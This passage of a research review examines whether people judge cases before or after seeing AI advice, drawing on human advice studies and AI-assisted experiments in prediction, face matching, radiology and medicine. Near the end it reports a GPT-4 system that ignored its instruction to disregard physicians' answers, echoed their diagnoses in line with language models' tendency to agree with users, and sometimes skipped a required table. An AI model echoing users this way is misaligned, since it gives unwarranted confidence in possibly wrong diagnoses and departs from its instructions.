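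They cite a 2003 study by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who first chose one of three options became less able to use other group members' opinions. Of the evidence they present, this is the most worrying for a yes-or-no workflow, because choosing between options is more like making a diagnosis than estimating calories is, and someone choosing an option can't move partway towards the advice.

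Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, varied whether people received advice before or after making their own guess. In one of their five studies, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed the age of someone in a photograph. Half received advice before they saw the photo. The others looked at the photo, guessed, saw the advice and could then revise their guess. The researchers told everyone that the advice was another participant's answer, but it was really the median guess of a separate group, which is usually more accurate than one person's guess.

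People who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who guessed first, although simple anchoring would have had the opposite effect. They tended to start from the advised number and settle a little above or below it, which Rader and colleagues call a push-away effect. They also had less confidence in the advice and were more likely to look for further cues. One plausible explanation is that someone told "42" before seeing the face looks for signs that 42 is wrong, while someone who has already guessed 41 takes 42 as confirmation.

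Another of the studies, with 1,232 people, tested accuracy and included some very bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people who saw bad advice first moved their estimates towards it, while those who saw good advice first moved theirs away from it. People who guessed before seeing the advice were more accurate than those who saw it first, and both groups did better than people who had no advice.

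This is the most favourable result for committing first in the research on human advisers. Guessing first helped people with both good and bad advice, which suggests that they used their own guess to judge whether the advice was sound. If it had only made them more sceptical, they would have made less use of the good advice too. But an error of 20 years is easy to spot after looking at the photo. A first judgement will be less useful for checking advice that is wrong but plausible, especially if the person and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes.

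### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. The calorie experiments fit this well. Blindfolded students gave six strangers' estimates roughly equal weight, while students who knew the food stayed much closer to their own estimate than to anyone else's.

Yaniv also points out that the more accurate half of his history students gave advice less weight, an average of 0.20 against 0.33 for the other half, presumably because they could recall more evidence for their own answers. This is weaker support, since anyone who realised they were more accurate would also rely on themselves more. But the accurate half's average error was 46 years, hardly better than their advisers' 50, so a weight of 0.20 was still much too low.

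A second explanation, consistency, is that people don't want to contradict an answer they have already given. If this were the main cause, discounting should fade when nobody has recorded an answer, but it didn't in the second calorie experiment. Yaniv adds that his students had little reason to defend a first answer, because they answered privately, earned money for accuracy and didn't have to justify their answers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also cite the frequent changes in their third experiment as evidence against this explanation. That argument is less convincing, because those students were replacing an estimate based on other people's numbers with their own opinion, and they might not have given up their own opinion as easily.

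People may also discount advice because they overrate themselves. Yaniv objects that such people wouldn't adjust to how good the advice is or how much they know, and his participants did both. But someone who always somewhat overrates herself can still give a good adviser more weight than a poor one, just not enough. The confidence ratings in the calorie experiments also suggest overconfidence. When the blindfolded students learned the name of the food, their average confidence that they were within 15% of the right answer rose from 44% to 60%, but their accuracy didn't improve.

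Overconfidence is hard to separate from access to reasons, because the reasons seem to produce the confidence. Advice can also worsen overconfidence. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish between revising an estimate and revising one's confidence in it. A person may barely change their estimate after receiving advice and still end up far too certain of it, and weight of advice would not detect this.

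*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter on advice taking, questions whether discounting is a mistake. People in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but they bring habits from a world in which trusting too readily can do serious harm. That could explain why people start out cautious, but it less easily explains why they discount advisers whose results they have been able to check.

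Access to reasons is the best-supported explanation for why people discount advice, and it makes the commit step look less risky. If people discount advice because they have thought about the question themselves, any workflow that gets them to examine the case properly will lead them to discount advice somewhat, whether or not they record an answer first.

### What carries over to AI advice

The participants in these experiments rarely knew how good their adviser was. Rader and colleagues' participants had reason to be wary of the median guess, since they thought it came from one stranger. An organisation can remove one good reason for discounting an AI system's advice by testing the system on cases with known answers and telling staff the result. But that may not be enough, since Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could see how accurate their advisers had been and still gave them too little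 weight. Average accuracy is also a weak guide to a particular case, and a tool may do worse on a clinic's own patients than it did in testing.

Discounting advice also increases error more when the adviser is much better than the person. With an equally good and independent peer, giving advice a weight of 0.27 makes the typical error 10% larger than it would be with the best weight. If the AI's error variance is a quarter of the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and a weight of 0.27 makes the typical error 66% larger than the best weight would. That error is also almost 50% larger than the AI's alone. People do give better advisers more weight, so the actual loss of accuracy should be smaller, but the modest loss Yaniv found with peers doesn't show how large it would be with a strong AI.

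People may care more about staying consistent at work than they did in the laboratory. Yaniv's students made private guesses about the Suez Canal that had no consequences for them. A radiologist's first judgement may stay in a log that her employer can read, and if she expects someone to count how often she changes her answer, she has a reason to stand by her first one.

Advice is also most useful when the adviser's errors are independent of the recipient's, and people sometimes reduce that independence themselves. In Yaniv's third experiment, the computer made up the advice by adding or subtracting years from each student's own estimate, and accuracy barely improved. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) show that people who mention their own estimate when asking for advice gain less from averaging it with the adviser's, because the adviser's answer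 then shares some of their error. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), they argue that people are more likely to mention their estimate after thinking a question through alone, because their own view is at the front of their mind.

A user's judgement can influence a language model's answer if it appears in the prompt, as when an accountant pastes in her conclusion and asks whether it is right. This can't happen with an image classifier that never receives the radiologist's answer. A commit-then-reveal workflow built on a language model should therefore record the user's first judgement but keep it out of the model's input until the model has answered.

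## Online experiments with AI advice

Rader and colleagues tested whether people decide better if they judge a case before seeing human advice. Since 2019, researchers have tested the same question with AI advice. Most participants have been crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for a few dollars, because judges and doctors are expensive and hard to recruit in large numbers. Researchers can randomly assign hundreds of crowdworkers to judge a case before or after seeing the advice, so any difference in accuracy should come from the order.

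### Predicting risk before seeing the score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen used two prediction tasks with known outcomes. In March 2019, 1,156 crowdworkers estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each read profiles of 40 real people and gave a risk from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. Green and Chen trained a statistical model on past cases to make the same estimates. For defendants, the model was about as accurate as the risk scores US courts use.

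A baseline group never saw the model's estimates. Another group saw each estimate while making their prediction, and people in the "update" condition made their own prediction first, then saw the estimate and could revise. Each prediction earned a score of 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted risk of default and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. A predicted risk of 30% therefore scored 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if the borrower defaulted.

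| Task | No model | Concurrent display | Update, first judgement | Update, final judgement | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| Loans | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.823 |

In both tasks, people who predicted first made significantly more accurate final predictions than people who saw the estimate straight away (p = 0.041 and 0.019). The differences were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations; psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. Green and Chen also compared several other designs with concurrent display, so neither p-value is strong evidence alone, but getting the same result in both tasks makes the finding more credible.

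More surprisingly, the first judgements of people in the update condition, made before they saw the model's estimate for a case, were almost as good as those of other people who had the estimate in front of them. They were also much better than those of the baseline group, who answered the same question with the same information. Green and Chen think that seeing the model's estimates on earlier cases had trained the update group. Its first judgements improved over the 40 defendants, and with loans they improved sharply after the first case. About two thirds of the group's total improvement over the baseline with defendants, and three quarters with loans, was already present in the first judgements.

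This is a benefit of committing first, but it probably makes people's first judgements less independent of the model's. Here the model was better than the people, so imitating it helped. If a model were worse than its users, learning from it could harm their first judgements too.

Committing first didn't make people better judges of the model. In both tasks, people in Green and Chen's update group tended to rate the model's accuracy lower when they had seen it perform better. They also didn't rely on it more in cases where its estimate was better. An ability to spot bad advice therefore probably doesn't explain why their decisions improved.

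The update condition also had the smallest racial disparities. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than people usually did, people in the concurrent display condition gave its estimate a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. In the update condition the gap was 0.07. These gaps are not quite comparable, because Green and Chen measured movement from each person's own first judgement in the update group, but from the baseline group's average in the other groups. The update group's figure therefore excludes any bias already present in the first judgement. A second measure, which treated all groups alike, compared how far people's final predictions departed from the model's for black and white defendants. That gap was 2.3 percentage points with concurrent display and 0.6 in the update condition, so some of the reduction seems to be real.

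### Making people think before they accept a suggestion

The 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is often cited as evidence for deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation. In it, 199 crowdworkers answered questions about meals with a simulated AI that correctly identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in 75% of them. Each person used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. On three of each 12, the AI failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

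| Choice of the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three forcing designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI gave wrong advice about a meal, forcing people to think cut their agreement with it on which ingredient to replace from 64% to 48%. They chose the right ingredient to replace more than three times as often, but still did far worse than people with no AI. For the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement, agreement with wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

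Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The advice was right on three quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that accuracy on those meals was about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong, but this applied to only the other quarter of the meals. This looks like the trade between overreliance and underreliance that the accuracy formula predicts when people become more sceptical of all advice.

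The result doesn't isolate the effect of committing first, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled that design with the 30-second wait and with advice on request. They found no significant differences among the three, but probably fewer than 50 people used each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The drop from 64% to 48% shows that some kind of interruption helps people resist bad advice, but the effect of committing first could be larger or smaller than that.

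Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They measured it with four questions. Among people above the median, cognitive forcing reduced agreement with wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. This second group followed the AI less even without forcing, but mainly because they made more mistakes of their own.

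Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped people high in need for cognition, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by 21 percentage points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The difference in gains was clearer for complete answers, which rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to about 6% in the low group. But they tested the two groups separately, and finding a significant gain in only one group doesn't establish that the gains differ.

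Users' ratings of the designs didn't match how well they performed with them. On a five-point scale, users rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64). People high in need for cognition, whose accuracy on bad advice had clearly improved, trusted the AI less under forcing (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use the system often (3.44 against 3.75). Other users' ratings barely changed. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse on the meals that the AI got wrong. An organisation that chose its interface by user preference could easily pick the one that leaves users most exposed to the AI's mistakes.

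### When wrong advice arrives after a sound judgement

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, isolated the effect of making a judgement before or after seeing the AI's advice. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a tool that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating and either confirm or change it, without first recording their own judgement.

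In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements pointing towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants chose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed that rating. The other half confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, then gave their own verdict with the rating no longer on screen.

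In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its rating gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. Once the first group had seen the rating, many of them switched to a wrong verdict, and only 43.2% were right. Among those who saw the rating first, 34.2% were right when they confirmed or changed their verdict, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

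Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first accepted the AI's wrong rating. Another 32 kept or reached the right verdict, so the remaining 32 must have settled on "medium". Most of the harm therefore came from people becoming unsure. A yes-or-no question would have made them choose, but the experiment doesn't show which answer they would have given.

For the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues recruited 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and gave them nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which had wrong AI ratings. Participants now gave their own estimate of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, those who judged first averaged 18, and those who had already seen the wrong rating averaged 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But at the step with the AI's rating on screen, the groups were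 again almost equal, and 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others got all three cases right.

Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that seems to conflict with theirs. People predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction, and changed their answers in only a minority of cases. One difference is that those participants knew the program was right 68% of the time. Agudo and colleagues' participants had no accuracy figure for their AI, though in the first experiment they had just seen it get two cases right.

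Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide first, using the AI's answer as a second opinion, and giving any disagreement to a third person or a committee. This fits their results well, because in both experiments the first judgement was more accurate than the final one when the AI was wrong, and only someone who can see the first judgement can recover it.

### Letting people ask for advice

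*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on a task that border guards and shop assistants do when they check photo IDs. Participants living in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs, but the researchers didn't tell participants this figure.

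In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key on 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice. Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with the key, because they often didn't ask for advice that would have corrected them. When the AI was wrong, people who hadn't asked for its answer did better than people who saw it.

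People followed advice more often when they had asked for it. They probably asked about the pairs they were least sure of, and someone with no firm view has good reason to follow an adviser, so this doesn't mean that asking makes people more trusting. Advice on request still offers little protection against wrong advice in the hardest cases, because those are the ones where people ask for advice and then follow it.

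In the second experiment, with 77 people, the AI's answer was always visible, and the key revealed a score for how similar the two faces were. People asked for the score on only 12.6% of pairs, and when they did, they agreed with the AI less often. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for an answer when they are undecided and for a score when they already doubt the answer. Seeing the score didn't resolve those doubts, even when the AI was right, and overall it helped no more than the answer alone.

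Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, showed people a second opinion alongside the AI's instead of asking them to decide first. Crowdworkers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's prediction on screen. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some also saw another opinion on every review, which the researchers said came from a fellow worker or a second AI. These people followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly.

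Participants in these experiments did not have to answer before seeing the AI's prediction, but the trade-off was similar to the one in the meal experiment. People may become more sceptical of an AI whenever they have a competing answer, whether or not they came up with it themselves. If so, a commit step works mainly by reliably giving people a competing answer.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, workers could request the second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues had noticed in the earlier experiments that unrequested second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right, which probably explains why always showing them didn't help.

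### Showing the advice only when it disagrees

The third experiment by Kokje and colleagues tested conditional reveal. The 86 participants each judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with concurrent display and 40 with conditional reveal. The researchers had warned them that disagreeing with the AI didn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

The experiment provides every quantity in the accuracy formula from the section on theory. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. People's first judgements were right 89.38% of the time when the AI was right and 74.42% of the time when it was wrong. They switched to right advice in 59.17% of disagreements and to wrong advice in 16.15%. This gives:

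final accuracy = 0.925 × (0.8938 + 0.1062 × 0.5917) + 0.075 × 0.7442 × 0.8385 = 0.9317

Before seeing the AI's answer, people were right 88.3% of the time. After seeing it, they corrected 5.8% of all decisions and changed 0.9% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.9 points. That gives a final accuracy of 93.2%, which matches, to rounding, the 93.17% that Kokje and colleagues measured.

People with conditional reveal were therefore slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but the difference of 0.67 percentage points is only about 23 decisions out of 3,440, too few to rule out chance. Their accuracy also didn't differ significantly from the 92.3% reached with concurrent display, although the mistakes were different.

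| Mistakes, as a share of all decisions | Concurrent display | Conditional reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake before any reveal | not recorded | 1.92% |
| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The third row shows a failure that conditional reveal hides. Suppose the photographs show two different men who look alike, and both the person and the AI answer "same man". Because they agree, the system shows nothing, and the person takes the blank screen as confirmation. The person and the AI gave the same wrong answer on 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. These cases made up about two thirds of the decisions in which someone ended up with the AI's wrong answer. An organisation that reviewed only disagreements would miss them.

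Showing the AI's answer every time would do little to prevent these errors, because the person would only see an answer that matched their own. It could help if the display also showed how close the score was to the cutoff. The model called two faces a match when their similarity score was above 60%, so a score of 61% might prompt a careful person to look again, but conditional reveal would hide that score.

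When the AI was wrong, people were significantly less accurate with conditional reveal than with concurrent display (about 62% versus 72%, based on the figures in the table). Kokje and colleagues attribute this to the shared errors, and point out that conditional reveal has the higher accuracy when those cases are excluded. But excluding them removes the hardest pairs from only one side of the comparison.

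If people were equally prone to the AI's mistakes in both conditions, they would have been wrong on about 26% of the pairs the AI got wrong without any advice. Concurrent display raised that to 28%, and conditional reveal to 38%. So the extra errors seem to come from the reveal, when people gave up right answers because the AI contradicted them. Alternatively, seeing a wrong answer alongside the faces may have made some people look for reasons to reject it, as Rader and colleagues' participants seemed to do with advice about ages. The evidence for either explanation is thin, because the AI was wrong on only nine pairs in the experiment and each person saw three of them in each condition.

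Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. That is a reasonable reading of the experiments with an answer key, but the table doesn't support it for conditional reveal, where people also rejected correct advice less often. They did agree with the AI less often on the pairs where its answer was visible, but conditional reveal shows the answer only after people have disagreed with it, so the design itself lowers the rate of agreement.

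After each disagreement with the AI, participants rated their confidence in their final answer. They were most confident when they had rightly rejected the AI's advice. When they had rightly accepted it, they were no more confident than when they made mistakes, which suggests that accepting a correction is uncomfortable.

### How much the order matters

The direct comparisons show differences in the same direction, though usually small ones. In this table, "judged first" means people recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, except in the meal experiment, where it covers all three forcing designs.

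| Experiment | What the figure measures | Saw the advice first or with the case | Judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, defendants | Prediction score | 0.774 | 0.782 |
| Green and Chen, loans | Prediction score | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Right with wrong advice on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
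| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | Right on all three cases with wrong advice on screen | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Kokje and colleagues, conditional reveal | Right, all pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Only Green and Chen's differences are statistically significant. Together, the results are consistent with a small benefit from judging first, and with no benefit on some tasks. They give little support to the fear that committing to an answer first makes people much worse at using good advice.

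The main evidence for that fear comes from a master's thesis, *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023). Its laboratory experiment used an investment task in which people tend to react too little to new information, an error called conservatism bias. One group received accurate algorithmic advice before making an estimate, another made an estimate first and could revise it after seeing the advice, and a third received no advice. Advice improved accuracy only for people who saw it before estimating. Those who estimated first adjusted their estimates, but stayed so close to their original figure that they were not significantly more accurate than people with no advice.

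Joaquin explains this by anchoring. If nearly everyone's own estimate is wrong in the same direction and the advice is sound, people who estimate first stay anchored to their error, and the advice would be a better starting point. This could explain why the result differs from that of Agudo and colleagues, whose participants read plain evidence and usually judged it correctly before they saw the AI's misleading advice. It can't be the whole explanation, because Green and Chen's crowdworkers were poor at predicting risk and still did better when they predicted first, although they had 40 cases in which to learn from the model.

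A newer laboratory experiment, described in *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026), could help to separate these explanations. It is designed around a series of forecasting decisions in a setting inspired by aviation. It varies whether people make their judgement before or after seeing the AI's advice, and whether they receive a warning about the AI's accuracy. The paper presents the design but no results yet.

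### The limits of lay samples and chosen error rates

Which design performs better in an experiment depends partly on how often the AI is wrong, which the researchers choose. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. The AI was right 75% of the time, so these effects roughly cancelled out, and the finding of no overall effect is specific to that rate. If people had behaved the same way with a 60% accurate AI, forcing would have raised overall accuracy from about 46% to 51%. With a 90% accurate AI, it would have lowered overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

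The face-matching figures show the opposite pattern. Conditional reveal did better than concurrent display when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so it would do better overall only if the AI was right more than about 85% of the time. Both calculations assume that people would respond in the same way to a more or less accurate AI. That assumption is only approximate, because Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on a more accurate face-matching system without being told its accuracy.

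Simulated mistakes may also be too easy for people to catch. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient on 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, compared with 42% overall, so these meals were no harder than usual for people. With the real face-recognition model, people's first judgements were 15 percentage points less accurate when the model was wrong, presumably because some faces are hard for both. Experiments with a simulated AI probably overstate the benefit of the commit step, because people and the AI make fewer of the same errors in them.

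Crowdworkers also bring less knowledge to the first judgement than a professional would. In Green and Chen's defendant task, the baseline group scored 0.750, exactly what they would have earned by answering 50% every time. A loan officer or a judge may make a better first judgement to check the AI against, but may also be more confident in it, which could make them slower to accept a correction. The gap between lay people and professionals depends on the task. Kokje and colleagues note that people who match faces for a living are no better at it than anyone else, so the study's volunteers may be a fair stand-in for passport officers.

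Agudo and colleagues likewise defend their lay sample by citing research in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. But they report that officials who use RisCanvi disagree with it just 3.2% of the time, while only 25 of the 150 people in their first experiment accepted the AI's wrong rating. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of the ratings that officials confirm may be right. Disagreeing is also harder for officials, who need a second person to approve any change to a RisCanvi rating, while participants in an online experiment only have to click a different button.

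## Experiments with clinicians

A few experiments have tested whether the results from lay people hold for clinicians, who have years of training and a settled way of working.

### Veterinary radiologists reading X-rays

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders with radiologists at Mars, who did a version of their ordinary work. Of the 24 recruited, 19 completed the task. Eleven saw the AI's scores with each X-ray, and eight committed to their answers before seeing the scores. Both groups had a median of nine years' experience. Everyone read the same 40 X-rays and gave an answer for 33 possible findings on each.

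The researchers favoured images on which radiologists disagree, to make any anchoring easier to detect. Between 10 and 13 other radiologists had already read each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it. A "wrong" answer in this study is therefore one that most colleagues would reject, but surgery or a biopsy would not always disprove it.

| | Concurrent display | Committed first |
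|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI did not flag | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The AI alone was right on 94% of findings. The difference in agreement is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference in accuracy isn't. The percentages for accuracy and agreement aren't very informative, because so few of the findings were present. Someone who always answered "absent" would have been right on 93% of all findings, more often than either group, and would have agreed with the AI on 89%. The gap between the groups is easier to see on the findings that the AI flagged, where it was six points (p = 0.07).

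The best evidence of anchoring comes from the red triangle that appeared beside any finding the AI scored at 60% or more. The radiologists could also see the scores, and a score of 61% is hardly better evidence than 59%. If they were much more likely to report a finding at 61%, the triangle must have influenced them beyond the information it gave about the dog. This test largely avoids Collins's objection that following a good adviser isn't a bias, because even a very good AI wouldn't justify a sudden jump in reporting at the cutoff.

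Fogliato and colleagues estimated that radiologists' chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the cutoff with concurrent display and by 11 points when they committed first (p < 0.01 for the difference). In the raw data, radiologists with concurrent display reported 20% of findings that scored just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it, while those who committed first reported 25% and 40%.

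The 11-point jump among the radiologists who committed first is odd, because they gave nearly all their answers before they could see any triangles. After the reveal, they added only 47 (4%) of the roughly 1,160 flagged findings they had been asked about. Most of their jump probably reflects which findings happened to fall on either side of the cutoff, or the straight lines the researchers fitted to the data. The other group read the same images, so its jump probably includes the same distortion. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 points, is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the triangles from the start.

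### Why so few radiologists changed their answers

The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation revised 70 of their 10,560 answers. When their answer differed from the AI's, they changed it about 5% of the time. Participants in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment switched far more often, even when the AI was wrong.

Of the 70 revisions, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged and 18 withdrew one that it hadn't. Fogliato and colleagues' other figures imply that the radiologists added about one in ten of the AI-flagged findings they had initially left out, and withdrew only about one in forty of their own findings that the AI hadn't flagged. The radiologists often spent very little time on the AI's output.

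Their reluctance seems to have made them somewhat less accurate. Each question had two possible answers, so in every disagreement either the radiologist or the AI was right. The AI was about four percentage points more accurate than this group, and they still disagreed on 11% of findings after the revisions, so the AI must have been right in roughly two thirds of those disagreements. The same calculation gives about two thirds for the concurrent group, so both groups rejected a lot of good advice. But the answer key was a vote among radiologists on images chosen partly because radiologists disagree about them, so some of those who kept their answers may have had good reasons.

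Fogliato and colleagues also analysed separately the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the answer key should be most reliable. When the AI was right about these findings, accuracy was 96% with concurrent display and 94% among those who committed first. When it was wrong, accuracy was 62% and 66% respectively. Theory predicts this trade-off if concurrent display makes people follow all advice more, but the standard errors are as large as four points, so chance could explain either difference. If the differences are real, concurrent display gives higher overall accuracy on these findings when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

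The flags mainly influenced the reporting of non-critical findings. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists reported it 76% of the time with concurrent display and 65% of the time when they committed first. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings and so paid less attention to the flags. That would make concurrent display less worrying, but the researchers decided on this comparison only after seeing their main results.

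### Time, second opinions and usefulness

Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow people down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. They suggest that the concurrent group may have used the time to consider the AI's output more carefully. The result is also very uncertain, because individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six. With 19 people, the study could easily have missed a difference of a minute per image.

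When radiologists reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those with concurrent display also wanted a colleague's second opinion more often, 11% of the time compared with 6% for those who had committed first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that the concurrent group gave more thought to the AI's disagreement. But the group that committed first had answered the question about a second opinion before they knew that the AI disagreed, and many may not have gone back to change their answer. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, which makes the averages unreliable.

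If the difference is real, radiologists in a commit-then-reveal workflow may be dismissing disagreements with the AI that are good reasons to consult a colleague. A designer could ask them again after the reveal whether they want a second opinion, at least for critical findings.

The radiologists who committed first liked the AI less. They found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the concurrent group (p = 0.11). The gap was under 10 percentage points on the first five images and as large as 30 on the last five, so they weren't getting used to the workflow. They also rated the AI lower for making them faster, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2 in the concurrent group (p = 0.05). Fogliato and colleagues attribute the dissatisfaction to the effort of reopening work that the radiologists had just finished. The AI also had less chance to help this group, because they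 had already made most of their findings by the time it appeared.

The study was too small to settle which order produces better readings. The researchers estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement, and they called a result significant at p < 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The task was also artificial, because the radiologists saw one image per dog, with no medical history, and knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers. The study gives fairly good evidence that the order changes how closely radiologists follow an AI, but very little evidence about whether their diagnoses improve.

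### Physicians and a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment, using a customised version of GPT-4. The trial appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and in a journal in 2026. The 70 physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded it on a 19-point scale.

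In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and read the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 wrote their answers first, using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response and decided whether to revise. In both groups, the system could produce a table comparing the physician's reasoning with its own and criticising each diagnosis.

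| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's response | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders wasn't significant (p = 0.22). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. So the order might not matter, or answering first might do moderate harm, but a large benefit from answering first looks unlikely with this system.

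On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient's treatment most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). This counts against committing first, although the interval is wide (1.1 to 16 points) and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. Seeing the AI's response still helped the physicians who answered first, whose scores on these parts then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

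The result doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the two groups didn't get the same advice. The physicians who answered first gave the model their answers along with the case. Its instructions were to ignore them while producing its own answers, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Its suggested next steps also matched the physician's completely in more cases, 52% compared with 24%.

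Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the clinician and connect it to language models' tendency to agree with users. When the AI repeats a physician's mistaken answer, she becomes more confident without good reason. The model also left out the comparison table in 10% of the cases where the physician answered first. The trial didn't test a system that withheld the physician's answers from the model until it had analysed the case.

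Physicians who answered first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.11). Six physicians in the answer-first group didn't follow the instructions on every case, for instance by pasting in the case without their answers. Excluding them raises that group's average to 723 seconds and makes the 92-second difference statistically significant. But excluding people from only one group can undo the balance that randomisation is supposed to create.

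Unlike the radiologists at Mars, these physicians were happy with either order, and about 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They were also much more willing to revise their answers. Fourteen of the 43 who answered first didn't chat with the AI beyond the required step, yet all fourteen changed something after reading its response. One reason may be that adding a diagnosis to a list, or a test to a plan, doesn't require a physician to admit that she was wrong, whereas changing "absent" to "present" does. The physicians had also volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been more enthusiastic about AI than most of their colleagues.

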